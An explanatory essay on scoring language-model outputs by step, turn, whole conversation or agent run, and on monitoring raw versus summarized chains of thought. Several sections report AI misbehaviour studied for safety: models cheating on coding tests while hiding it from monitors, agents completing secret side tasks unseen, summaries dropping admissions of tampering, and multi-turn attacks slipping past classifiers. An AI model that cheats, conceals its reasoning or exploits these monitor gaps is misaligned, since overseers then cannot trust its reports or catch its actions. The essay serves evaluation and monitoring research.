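Some errors look plausible when the model makes them. If it misreads "a further 10% off" as 10% of the original price, every later calculation can still be correct. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) therefore tells the model to find the step where the reasoning first went wrong, rather than the one where the failure becomes visible. Reruns can help find that step, because if the model never notices the misreading, its success rate should drop where the misreading occurred, however plausible that step looks.

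A scorer may also need to read ahead. Zhang and colleagues gave their process reward model the later steps and its own earlier verdicts before it scored the current step. They found that a version without access to the later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases. Access to those steps reduced this to 15.7%, mostly because the model stopped penalising detours that proved worthwhile.

The benefit is less clear in the overall results. On ProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter model that reads ahead scored 74.3, the same as an existing 7-billion-parameter model that doesn't, so it is still more efficient for its size. The method also worked on agents, which search, click and carry out tasks over many steps. A 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest error in 54% of agent runs, compared with 45% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1. But a scorer that reads ahead can't judge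 a step while the reasoning is still in progress, unless a model first writes a possible continuation.

### Steps that correct earlier steps

Self-correction makes it unclear how to label the steps after an error, and conventions differ. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first wrong step, so steps 3 and 4 of the coat solution would have no labels. Pandit and colleagues labelled every step and marked a step wrong if it was derived from an earlier mistake. Steps 3 and 4 abandon the mistake, so they would probably be labelled correct. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats every step after the first error as incorrect when testing on ProcessBench, including the step that fixes it. The choice of convention could therefore change whether a scorer's judgement of step 3 counts as right.

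Separate labels for different kinds of steps would be more informative for reasoning models that often revise their work. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ordinary solution steps, steps that detect an error and steps that fix one. *BRIAR* has an LLM judge decide whether a segment introduces a new error, whether it re-examines earlier work, and whether that re-examination puts a failing solution back on course. Errors inherited from earlier segments don't count against the segment being judged.

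To account for self-correction in their rerun labels, Xie and colleagues counted a rerun as a failure for a step if it reached the correct answer only by explicitly revising that step. When one of the Qwen models did the reruns, this raised agreement with human labels from 61% to 68% or 71%, depending on which judge checked for revisions. A reward model trained on the filtered labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the original labels. Having the reward model repeatedly replace labels that conflicted strongly with its predictions raised the score to 57.4.

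*First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight reasoning models and found that most of their reflections confirmed an answer the model already had, so an evaluator can't assume that words such as "wait" or "let me check" mark a correction.

### Safety scores for thoughts

Operators also score reasoning steps for safety, and a similar problem arises because a model may consider something harmful in order to reject it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help getting photos from her ex-boyfriend's email account. The table shows two ways the model might reason, with invented risk scores from 0 to 1.

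| Reasoning | Thought | Score for the thought alone | Score for the reasoning so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a bad option | "I could explain how to reset his password." | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | "He hasn't agreed to that, so I won't." | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | "I'll suggest she asks him for the photos." | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Builds a harmful plan | "She still has his old phone." | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| | "His provider texts reset codes to it." | 0.10 | 0.45 |
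| | "I'll tell her to request one tonight." | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Scoring each thought alone gets both cases wrong if the operator uses the highest score. It flags the reasoning that rejects the password option, and it misses the plan because no single thought in the plan looks dangerous. Scoring all the reasoning so far catches the plan. It also avoids flagging the reasoning that rejects the password option, but only if the operator uses the latest score instead of the highest. When the password thought is scored, the rejection hasn't been written yet, so neither method can take it into account.

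This is less of a problem for reasoning than for an answer that the user reads as it appears. The operator can usually wait until the model is about to answer or, if it is an agent, about to act. The answer or action needs its own score, because a model can write that it won't do something and then do it.

Scores for the reasoning so far can still show which thought caused a change. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does this for maths by taking a reward model's score at the end of each step and subtracting its score at the end of the previous step. In the table, the rejection would get 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70, which marks it as the thought that made the reasoning safer. An evaluator could also apply the rerun method from Du and colleagues, setting $r$ to 1 when the model ends up giving harmful help. That would measure whether considering the password reset made such help more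 likely, but it is far too slow for live use.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, built a system that scores every thought while the model reasons. A score of 1 means safe, and the total is a weighted sum:

$$S = 0.3\,S_{\text{words}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{meaning}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{context}}$$

The first part of the system searches a thought for sensitive words, the second is a small model that interprets the thought, and the third assesses it within the wider reasoning. The system stops the reasoning if a thought is clearly unsafe. If a thought is doubtful, the system scores several paraphrases of it and rewrites the thought if the scores vary widely.

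The context score has little influence on the total. If the password thought gets 0.2 for its words and 0.3 for its meaning, even a perfect context score brings the total to only 0.41. A rejection the model hasn't written yet can't raise the total at all.

Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 59% of 195 prompts designed to get around its safety training when it had no protection, 45% with a filter on the final output and 12% with the full system. This doesn't show that scoring thoughts is better than scoring outputs in general, because the full system also rewrites text and uses different classifiers from the filter. The full system also lowered average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks from 78.8% to 71.9%. Pan and colleagues suggest that some of the benchmark questions triggered the safety checks. They didn't separately test harmless reasoning that raises a bad option and rejects it, where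 false alarms seem most likely.

Any method that scores reasoning also depends on what the model writes down. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor. A monitor that read the entire chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheating. They then trained the model further to make its reasoning more informative about its output. After that, the same monitor caught 37% of the cheating, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated on fewer tasks, 27% instead of 86%.

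## Scoring single turns or the conversation so far

Unlike a chain of thought, a conversation has at least two writers, and a user's later message can reveal a purpose that nobody could have guessed when the model wrote its earlier replies. Evaluation designers have to decide how much of a conversation the scorer reads and whether each score describes a single turn or everything said so far. Many studies count a user's message and the model's reply as one turn.

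*Turn-alone scoring* rates each reply using only that reply and the message it answers. *Turn-in-context scoring* also rates one reply at a time, but the scorer reads everything that came before it. *Whole-conversation scoring* gives one score to the complete conversation, or to everything an agent did on a task. *Cumulative scoring* repeats the whole-conversation score after every turn, using the text so far. The table shows what a careful scorer could notice under each design.

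| What happens | Turn alone | Turn in context | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 4 contradicts reply 1 | nothing | a contradiction at turn 4, even if reply 1 was the wrong one | a contradiction, with no location |
| The model promises a summary at the end and never writes one | nothing | the omission, if the scorer knows which turn was the last | the omission |
| A harmful goal emerges over several requests | nothing | the goal, from the turn that makes it clear | the goal |
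| The model gives a wrong answer and corrects it later | the mistake | the mistake and the correction, separately | both, but the instructions must say whether to forgive the mistake |

Some benchmarks test only for faults that span turns. Gupta and Siegel's *MultiChallenge Update* lists the four abilities its benchmark covers: keeping to earlier instructions, using earlier details, staying consistent, and reliably editing successive versions of a text. Scoring each turn alone could hardly measure any of them.

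### Five harmless turns and one harmful conversation

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for five things and it helps with each. The operator wants to act on any risk score above 0.5. The scores in this table are invented.

| Turn | What the man asks for | Turn alone | Turn in context | Conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the time of day when his mother, who has dementia, is likely to be most confused | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
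| 2 | the papers a bank needs before it pays a customer's savings to a relative | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | a short letter saying that £40,000 was a gift to a son | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 4 | the same letter in an old woman's words, ready to sign this evening | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | an easy recipe for two | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Gift letters are common, and no turn looks alarming by itself. Together, the requests look like a plan to get a confused woman to sign away her savings. Turn-in-context scoring detects this at turn 4 and then correctly rates the recipe as harmless. However, the mean of its five scores is only 0.28, so an operator who averages them will miss the plan.

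Scoring turns separately can also fail replies that are right in context. A history teacher asks for one false statement per message for her pupils to correct, with the answers at the end. In its first four replies, the model writes that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1166, that Henry VIII had eight wives, that Victoria became queen in 1873 and that the Great Fire of London broke out in 1606. Its fifth reply is "1066, six, 1837 and 1666". A scorer that checks the accuracy of each turn separately passes the first because that turn includes the teacher's request. It fails the next three as false and the last as meaningless, although the model did what the teacher wanted.

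The designs also differ in which turns get the blame. Under turn-alone scoring, every turn that fails is to blame, so in the savings example none is. Under turn-in-context scoring, the blame falls on turn 4, the first to cross the threshold, though the letter from turn 3 contributed a lot. A single score for the whole conversation doesn't show which turns are to blame. With cumulative scores, an evaluator can subtract each score from the next, as with reasoning steps. The scores rise by 0.13, 0.30, 0.40 and 0 at turns 2 to 5, so most of the blame falls on turns 3 and 4.

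Evaluators need a rule for mistakes that the model later corrects. If a model tells a camper that a mushroom is edible and corrects itself two turns later, the conversation ends with the right advice, but the camper may already have eaten the mushroom. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in 195 everyday conversations, still counts unsafe advice that is later corrected. Its verdict covers the whole conversation, but the judge checks each reply against the information available when it was written, so later evidence doesn't make an earlier reply unsafe. Forgiving corrected mistakes would make more sense for a coding assistant whose user keeps only the final version.

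### The same task in one message or several

A model's score on single messages poorly predicts how it will do when the user explains a task gradually. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user, played by a language model, first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one detail per message.

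Fifteen models attempted the tasks ten times in each of three conditions: with the original instruction, with the pieces spread over several turns, and with all the pieces listed in one message. Spreading the pieces over turns lowered scores by 39% on average. With the one-message list, models kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction into pieces lost little information.

Laban and colleagues also examined whether the models had become less able or less consistent. If $S$ is the set of scores from repeated runs of one task, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

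$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. On average, a model's scores on good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. An evaluator who runs each conversation once can't tell a model that never solves a task from one that had a bad run.

The scoring rule did not cause the drop. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that a conversation receives its highest turn score and ends as soon as the model answers correctly. A model in the gradual condition therefore had several attempts and still did worse than a model with one. This rule is generous, and scoring only the last answer may be more realistic where a user can't tell which attempt is right.

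The drop also depends on the task. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document two sentences at a time, quality didn't fall. Each new pair mostly adds to the translation without changing what the model has already written, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Turn-level scores are much safer for tasks like this translation.

Newer models still do worse when the user explains a task gradually. In a later test by Laban's team, reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same split tasks but scored only the final reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between single-message and multi-message scores was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193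 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest single-message scores but not the smallest gap.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Laban and colleagues suspect that models answer too early and then hold on to their wrong assumptions. On code and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 points when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. Both explanations could be true, since a model that misreads the user's first message may well answer too early.

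Comparing scores across the turns of ordinary conversations can't show how much of a drop is due to the conversation itself. On medical questions from real patients, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, but the follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder. *TurnWise* (2026) controls for this better by having a judge choose between a model's reply in a conversation and the same model's reply to an equivalent single message. If the in-conversation replies win less than 50% of the time, the model does worse in conversation.

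### Replaying a conversation with one reply changed

If early replies cause later failures, changing them should help. Li and colleagues tested this on finished conversations by replacing every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", keeping the user's messages, and having the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Across the five models, scores averaged about 0.19 lower with several messages than with one, so removing the earlier replies recovered roughly a seventh of that gap.

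This probably understates the harm from bad replies, because the edit removes good ones too. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes but also 15% of successes into failures. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies had nearly the same effect, so the gain didn't come merely from shortening the conversation.

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues replaced one at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. The model then rewrites all its later replies to the recorded user messages, and the effect of turn $t$ is

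$$\Delta_t = S(\text{turn } t \text{ replaced}) - S(\text{original})$$

A positive effect suggests that the original reply did damage. The team ran this test on 237 conversations that had scored clearly worse than the single-message version. At least one replacement helped in 64% of them, and several helped in two thirds of those. Averaged over conversations, 32% of the replacements helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% hurt.

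Some of these gains are probably luck. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, and the researchers had chosen conversations with bad outcomes, which tend to improve on a second try. If a failed conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding on any rerun, six independent reruns would produce at least one success 47% of the time, even if no edit mattered. Li and colleagues repeated the test that showed the largest effect in each of 60 conversations two more times, and 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. The method also keeps the user's messages fixed, although a real user would often have responded differently to a different reply.

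Like the rerun tests for decisive reasoning steps, Turn Surgery measures how much a reply influenced the outcome, not whether it was wrong.

### When turn scores and conversation scores agree

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored the same conversations both turn by turn and as a whole in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*. In each of 810 conversations of up to ten turns, a language model played a user with a condition such as depression or mania who tried to draw unsafe behaviour from one of nine chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the turns and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the whole conversations. The mean of a conversation's turn scores correlated with its overall score at 0.87.

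That is close agreement, but it leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained (0.87² is 0.76). Some of the agreement probably comes from large differences between chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, the best chatbot averaged 1.02 and the next best 3.02. Mean turn scores may therefore be reliable for ranking chatbots but inaccurate for individual conversations.

The mean also ignores order. A conversation that scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 has the same mean as one that scores 8, 6, 4 and 2, but most people would find the first more worrying. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, a gradual rise, an early rise that lasted, and a rise followed by recovery. Risk rose over the conversations on average, partly because the simulated user was designed to keep pushing and to stop once the chatbot had failed.

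In mental health conversations, high scores in the last turns can also hide early failures. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a simulated 17-year-old who tells GPT-4o about self-harm. The model's mean score for recognising the crisis was 6.76, but it scored as low as 3.6 in the early turns, when the teenager disclosed the self-harm. Scores usually return to between 9 and 10 near the end of such conversations, which raises the mean. Reporting the lowest turn score would have revealed the failure.

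Turn scores can also be high when the user doesn't get what they wanted. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents that use software tools while talking to a user. Ranking the agents by dialogue quality gave quite a different order from ranking them by task completion rate, with a correlation of only 0.23. Every agent completed fewer than 40% of its dialogues.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a judge that checked a food-ordering chatbot in conversations of five to nine user turns. In one typical problem, a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says to confirm the order. Whether the chatbot confirms the right order depends on a proposal from three turns earlier. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in a batch of 100 conversations, but the automated pass/fail gate for conversations flagged none of them.

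Zhang and colleagues write that the judge caught fewer problems as the necessary context grew, but their data suggest a simpler cause for the gate's failure. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so nothing the judge wrote could affect it. In 220 conversations, the judge flagged a possible bug in 125. It described 114 of these as problems with the order or its confirmation, but filed 113 under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no category for keeping track of an order. Giving the judge more context wouldn't have helped much without a category for these problems.

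People also find some conversation-level judgements harder than others. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that its judge's agreement with people (weighted kappa) was 0.70 on whether a conversation sounded natural and 0.51 on whether it was coherent as a whole. The judge still ranked clearly different systems in the same order as people 84% of the time. In *DialFork* (2026), annotators agreed much more on which turn a fault began in (0.89 on Krippendorff's coefficient) than on how to rate the conversation (0.48). The judge's agreement with them was 0.82 on the turn and 0.70 on the rating. These figures come from only 25 conversations, but they suggest that it is useful to ask annotators where things went wrong as well as how bad the result was.

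### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

An agent may take a hundred steps between two messages from the user, so a single score for its run is little help in working out what to fix. Checking only the final result can also miss damage done along the way. For example, a check that the agent booked the right hotel would not detect that it also cancelled another booking. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs in which agents used websites, and recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. The common rule-based checks missed some real successes and so reported success rates that were too low.

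Judges find it much harder to locate errors than to decide whether a run succeeded. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 records of agent runs with errors marked by people. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), TRAIL's location score is the share of a judge's reported errors that match a marked one. Like the precision of an answer's claims, this share doesn't account for errors the judge missed.

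*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with simple guessing on 143 of the TRAIL runs. The judge came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of runs and never found the exact step. Random guessing would score about 16% on the same measure, because the runs averaged about 32 steps and five of them count as correct when a guess can be off by two. Always choosing the middle step found the exact error in 10% of information-search runs and 3% of programming runs. But GPT-4o is old and saw only each step's name, status and attributes, so a current judge that reads the full text should do better.

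Most later benchmarks label one step per run, but they define that step differently. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators mark the earliest step that directly caused the failure. Its runs average 29 steps for customer service and 120 for programming. The annotators don't rerun anything, so the label is their estimate of what would have happened if that step had been different. They also start from suggestions by language models, which may make the labels easier for similar models to match.

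*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead has a judge look for the first mistake, on the grounds that a long run usually goes wrong at one step and that error affects every later step. Its benchmark has 1,423 runs, including 538 successful ones that test whether a judge reports errors that aren't there. Li and colleagues often found several replies whose replacement improved the outcome, which is consistent with a single first mistake. If a model misreads a date at turn 2 and repeats the error at turns 3 and 4, replacing any of the three replies might help.

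Scores from these benchmarks are hard to compare. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that one test on a popular collection of failed runs requires judges to identify both the right agent and the exact step, while its own ranking requires only the step. On its 126 runs, a frontier model scored highest, but eight judges' scores were too close to rank them reliably.

### What cumulative scores inherit

A cumulative score after turn 5 includes turns 1 to 4, so it can stay high even when turn 5 adds nothing wrong. In the savings example, the recipe request gets 0.85, which accurately describes the conversation but not the request itself. An operator who blocks replies by this score would refuse the recipe. That may be reasonable for a dangerous user, but the score is a poor measure of how often the model writes harmful replies.

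A false alarm also carries over to later turns. If a scorer misreads turn 3 of a harmless 40-turn conversation and the flag stays up, a count of flagged turns shows 38 errors, although the scorer made only one mistake. Counting only the first flag in each conversation avoids this. The operator could also let the score fall when later turns explain the earlier one, but then a few harmless messages after a harmful request might lower the score too.

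Scores from the same conversation are also not independent, and this applies to turn-in-context scores as well. With $n$ conversations of $m$ turns each, and a correlation of $r$ between any two scores from the same conversation, the formula for averaging correlated token scores gives an effective number of independent scores:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

For 100 conversations of ten turns and $r = 0.6$, this is 1,000 / 6.4, or about 156. Treating the 1,000 scores as independent would make the error bars two and a half times too narrow. Li and colleagues avoid this in Turn Surgery by resampling whole conversations, with all their edits, when they calculate error bars.

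Rereading is costly here too: a judge that starts again after each of 40 turns reads 820 turns in total.

Short events are also easier to miss in a long record. Domhan and Zhu found that the translation judges they tested listed fewer errors as texts got longer. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11% of attack requests in short prompts and 55% in very long ones, though the larger Flash and Pro models did no worse on the long ones. All three models had more trouble with conversations that began innocently and turned into attack requests over several turns than with short attack prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the team's preferred probe each missed 8.6% of the short prompts, but Flash missed 13.5% of the conversations and the probe missed 26%. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different attacks.

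### Summarizing each interaction, then all of them

Some harm is spread over more text than any judge can read at once. A single request to click a button on a website doesn't show whether it came from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for this kind of harm among users who let Claude operate a computer.

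1. A language model summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and the model's output. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred and records what the user wanted and any real-world results.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report cites typical interactions.
3. The instructions define levels of harm with examples, and the model assigns a level to the pattern. They also tell it to flag clearly harmful uses that are not on the list.
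4. A person reads the reports that suggest a violation. If the reviewer agrees with a report, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

The scored unit is a user's whole pattern of activity, and the context is a set of summaries. This is possible because the summaries are much shorter than the interactions. At 100,000 tokens each, 300 interactions would total 30 million tokens, but 300 summaries of 300 tokens each total 90,000. A classifier that reduces each interaction to a number would shorten the context even more, but you couldn't tell from 300 low risk scores that all 300 interactions included a click on the same advertisement.

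The open-ended instructions helped the system flag attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the list of harms didn't explicitly cover. Excluding use by known testers, the most harmful use that Sumers and colleagues report was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic uses the summaries alongside its ordinary classifiers, which are better suited to blocking a single harmful request immediately.

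The team's reviewers compared individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. But if 4% of summaries are inaccurate, a report based on 300 of them draws on about 12 inaccurate ones. Such errors hardly matter for a click farm, because the same behaviour appears in hundreds of summaries. They matter much more for a single serious request, which never reaches the second model if the first summary leaves it out.

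The evidence for the reports on whole users is weaker. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable, but reviewers read a user's original interactions only after agreeing that the report showed a possible violation. Such checks can reveal false alarms but not harmful users whose reports looked innocent. To estimate how many harmful users the system misses, reviewers would also have to read the original interactions of a random sample of users it had cleared.

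## Scoring raw reasoning or a summary of it

People who score a model's chain of thought often can't see the original text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show outsiders only summaries of what their hosted models write before answering, so a score that a paper attributes to a model's reasoning may be based on another model's summary of it. By contrast, Anthropic's reviewers chose to summarize what users did with Claude, and they could open the original interactions when a report looked worrying.

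### What the developers show

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for programmers who use Claude, is the most explicit about summarized reasoning. A different model from the one the programmer is using writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw text. On many newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, programmers get no reasoning text unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic says it summarizes the reasoning to prevent misuse.

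OpenAI's interface likewise never returns raw reasoning tokens and includes a summary only on request, according to *Reasoning models*. OpenAI gives safety as the reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Google charges for all of Gemini's thinking but also returns only a summary. The main exceptions are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open gpt-oss models to return the raw reasoning by default.

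A summary of a model's reasoning can be hard to distinguish from the raw reasoning. In an example from OpenAI, a model answers that the capital of France is Paris. The summary of its reasoning is about 75 words long, written in the first person, and describes wanting to add a hint of the city's charm before settling on a direct answer. A judge might score this as the model's own deliberation, but an outsider can't tell whether the raw reasoning mentioned charm or the summarizer added it. In the example from Anthropic, the model does a short calculation of a greatest common divisor, and the summary seems to keep every line.

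Summaries can also change when the model under test does not. AWS's *Extended thinking* warns that the prompt for Claude's summarizer may change, so scores for the same model from March and September may not be comparable. Summaries can also be missing. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirms that o3 sometimes leaves them out, particularly when it has tools. An evaluator who drops runs without summaries therefore loses mostly agent runs, often the ones that matter most for safety.

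On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest, so the summary is probably more likely to include a remark made near the start of the reasoning than the same remark made later.

OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens, so an evaluator can at least see how much shorter the summary is than the full reasoning. If a model used 12,000 tokens to reason and the judge read a 400-token summary, the judge read a text one thirtieth as long.

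### How a summary changes a score

The examples in this table are invented.

| Change | Raw reasoning | Possible summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends disappear | "Try 17. No. Try 19. No. Try 23. Yes, 23 divides it." | "I tested small primes and found that 23 divides the number." |
| An admission disappears | "I can't find the bug. I'll just return 12, since that's what the test expects." | "I changed the function so that it passes the test." |
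| Doubt disappears | "1998? Could be 1989. I'll go with 1998." | "I identified the year as 1998." |
| The argument becomes tidier | the four steps of the coat problem, including the wrong price of £35 | "I took 20% off £50 and then 10% off £40, which gives £36." |

The first change is mostly welcome. LLM judges get less thorough as texts get longer, and nobody needs to read every failed division. The second can ruin an evaluation. Suppose a model cheats on 200 of 1,000 coding tasks and mentions it once in each chain of thought. A judge that catches such a remark 90% of the time will find 180 of the 200 in the raw reasoning. If the remark survives summarizing 70% of the time, and the judge is just as good at spotting it in a summary, the judge will find

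$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 200 = 126$$

Detection falls from 90% to 63%, and the model seems to cheat on 12.6% of tasks instead of 18%.

Here the missing remarks make the model look less faulty than it is, but in a test of honesty they would make it look worse. For example, an evaluator might give models a hint and count how often the models that use the hint admit it. Every admission that the summarizer drops would then make the model look less candid.

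More generally, let $s$ be the chance that the remark survives, $d$ the chance that the judge catches it in a summary that contains it, and $f$ the chance that the judge flags a summary that doesn't. The detection rate on summaries is

$$D = s\,d + (1-s)\,f$$

With $f = 0.05$, detection in the example is 64.5%, although the extra 1.5 points come from lucky guesses. Scoring summaries can also detect more than scoring raw reasoning. If the raw reasoning is so long that the judge catches only half of the remarks in it, the 63% detected from summaries is higher.

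An evaluator who knew $s$ and $d$ could correct for the loss by dividing 126 by 0.63, which gives the original 200 cases of cheating. But outsiders can't measure $s$ for a hosted model, and it probably varies with the kind of remark. A plan that the model discusses for ten paragraphs will almost certainly appear in some form in the summary, but a half-sentence admission may not.

The loss also distorts comparisons between developers. Suppose admissions of cheating appear equally often in two models' raw reasoning, but one company's summarizer keeps 90% of them and the other's keeps 70%. If the same judge catches 90% of the admissions left in each set of summaries, the detection rates are 81% and 63%, a difference due entirely to the summarizers.

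Some kinds of scoring don't work on summaries. A process reward model would probably give the summary of the coat problem full marks, because the summary omits both the wrong step and its correction. To find the decisive steps, researchers rerun the model from each one, which requires the exact text the model was continuing. Researchers can also edit a chain of thought to see whether the answer changes, but editing a summary can't affect the answer because, as Anthropic notes, the thinking model never receives the summary.

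### Raw traces from GPT-5 and summaries from Claude

In January 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published a relevant comparison. Each agent got a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and a secret side task, such as counting the odd numbers in a list. A *monitor*, here an LLM judge that looks for unwanted behaviour, read the main task and a record of the run and rated how likely the agent was to have been doing something else. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of runs without a side task.

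METR then compared how often monitors caught successful side tasks with and without access to the agent's reasoning. The monitors read GPT-5's raw reasoning but only a summary of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The last column, calculated from METR's averages, is the share of cases missed without the reasoning that the reasoning helped to catch.

| Agent | Reasoning shown | Caught without it | Caught with it | Gain | Misses removed |
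|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | raw | 52% | 80% | 28 points | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | summarized | 72% | 78% | 6 points | 21% |

The list of findings at the start of METR's post still gives a gain of over 50 points for GPT-5. That fits the figures of 30% and 88% that METR published before a correction in July 2026. The corrected results show a gain of 28 points.

METR suggests that summarizing may explain part of the difference, but it also notes that monitors caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 so often without seeing its reasoning that there was less left to gain. The last column of the table partly adjusts for this, and the summaries still helped less. But the cases monitors missed with Claude may have been harder than those they missed with GPT-5, and raw reasoning might not have revealed them either.

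The two agents' runs also differed in ways that calculation can't correct. METR counted only runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor could process the whole record, so the two sets of runs were not comparable. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the GPT-5 runs with raw reasoning, so different monitors may have contributed to the averages. For runs with visible reasoning, METR could use only main tasks that were already public, so even the 52% and the 80% may come from different mixes of tasks.

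The study was also small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks. About six innocent runs determined each threshold, and some confidence intervals for individual agent-monitor pairs were around 50 points wide.

The records help explain why raw reasoning is useful. Most of the side tasks missed by GPT-5, the strongest monitor, were ones that an agent could do in its reasoning. After counting odd numbers, for example, the agent only has to write one digit to a file, so a monitor that sees only the file has little evidence of the task. A monitor that reads the raw reasoning can see the counting, but a summary may omit it if the summarizer treats it as unimportant.

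Raw reasoning can make a record too long for a monitor to process, a problem that summaries avoid. This was the main reason that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23% of its runs and DeepSeek R1 could not process 8.7%. In its main results, METR counted these failures as if the monitor had found nothing suspicious. The catch rates in the table leave out these runs, but METR suspects that the shorter runs that remain are easier to monitor, so the 80% may be too high for long runs.

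### Reasoning compared with actions and answers

A better-controlled comparison, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), shows how much worse a monitor performs when it sees no reasoning. The paper introduces 13 tests across 24 environments. In some tests, the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. Others use maths problems with only a few possible solution methods, so a correct answer implies that the model used one of them. Others set tasks where the outcome reveals what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but all the code's tests pass, the model must have tampered with something.

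Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind these tests, define *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behaviour. They measure it by multiplying the true-positive rate (TPR) by the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of acceptable items that the monitor correctly passes:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

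A monitor that guesses at random has a g-mean² of 0.25, and one that flags everything has a g-mean² of 0. F1 would be misleading here because models misbehave at different rates. A monitor that is right about 99% of the bad runs and 99% of the good ones has an F1 of 0.99 if half of the runs are bad, but only 0.66 if 1% are. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

Guan and colleagues had monitors assess the same models from the chain of thought alone, from the actions and final answers alone, or from everything. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that read only the actions and answers, and those that read everything generally did best. The advantage was not universal, and monitorability was very low in Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

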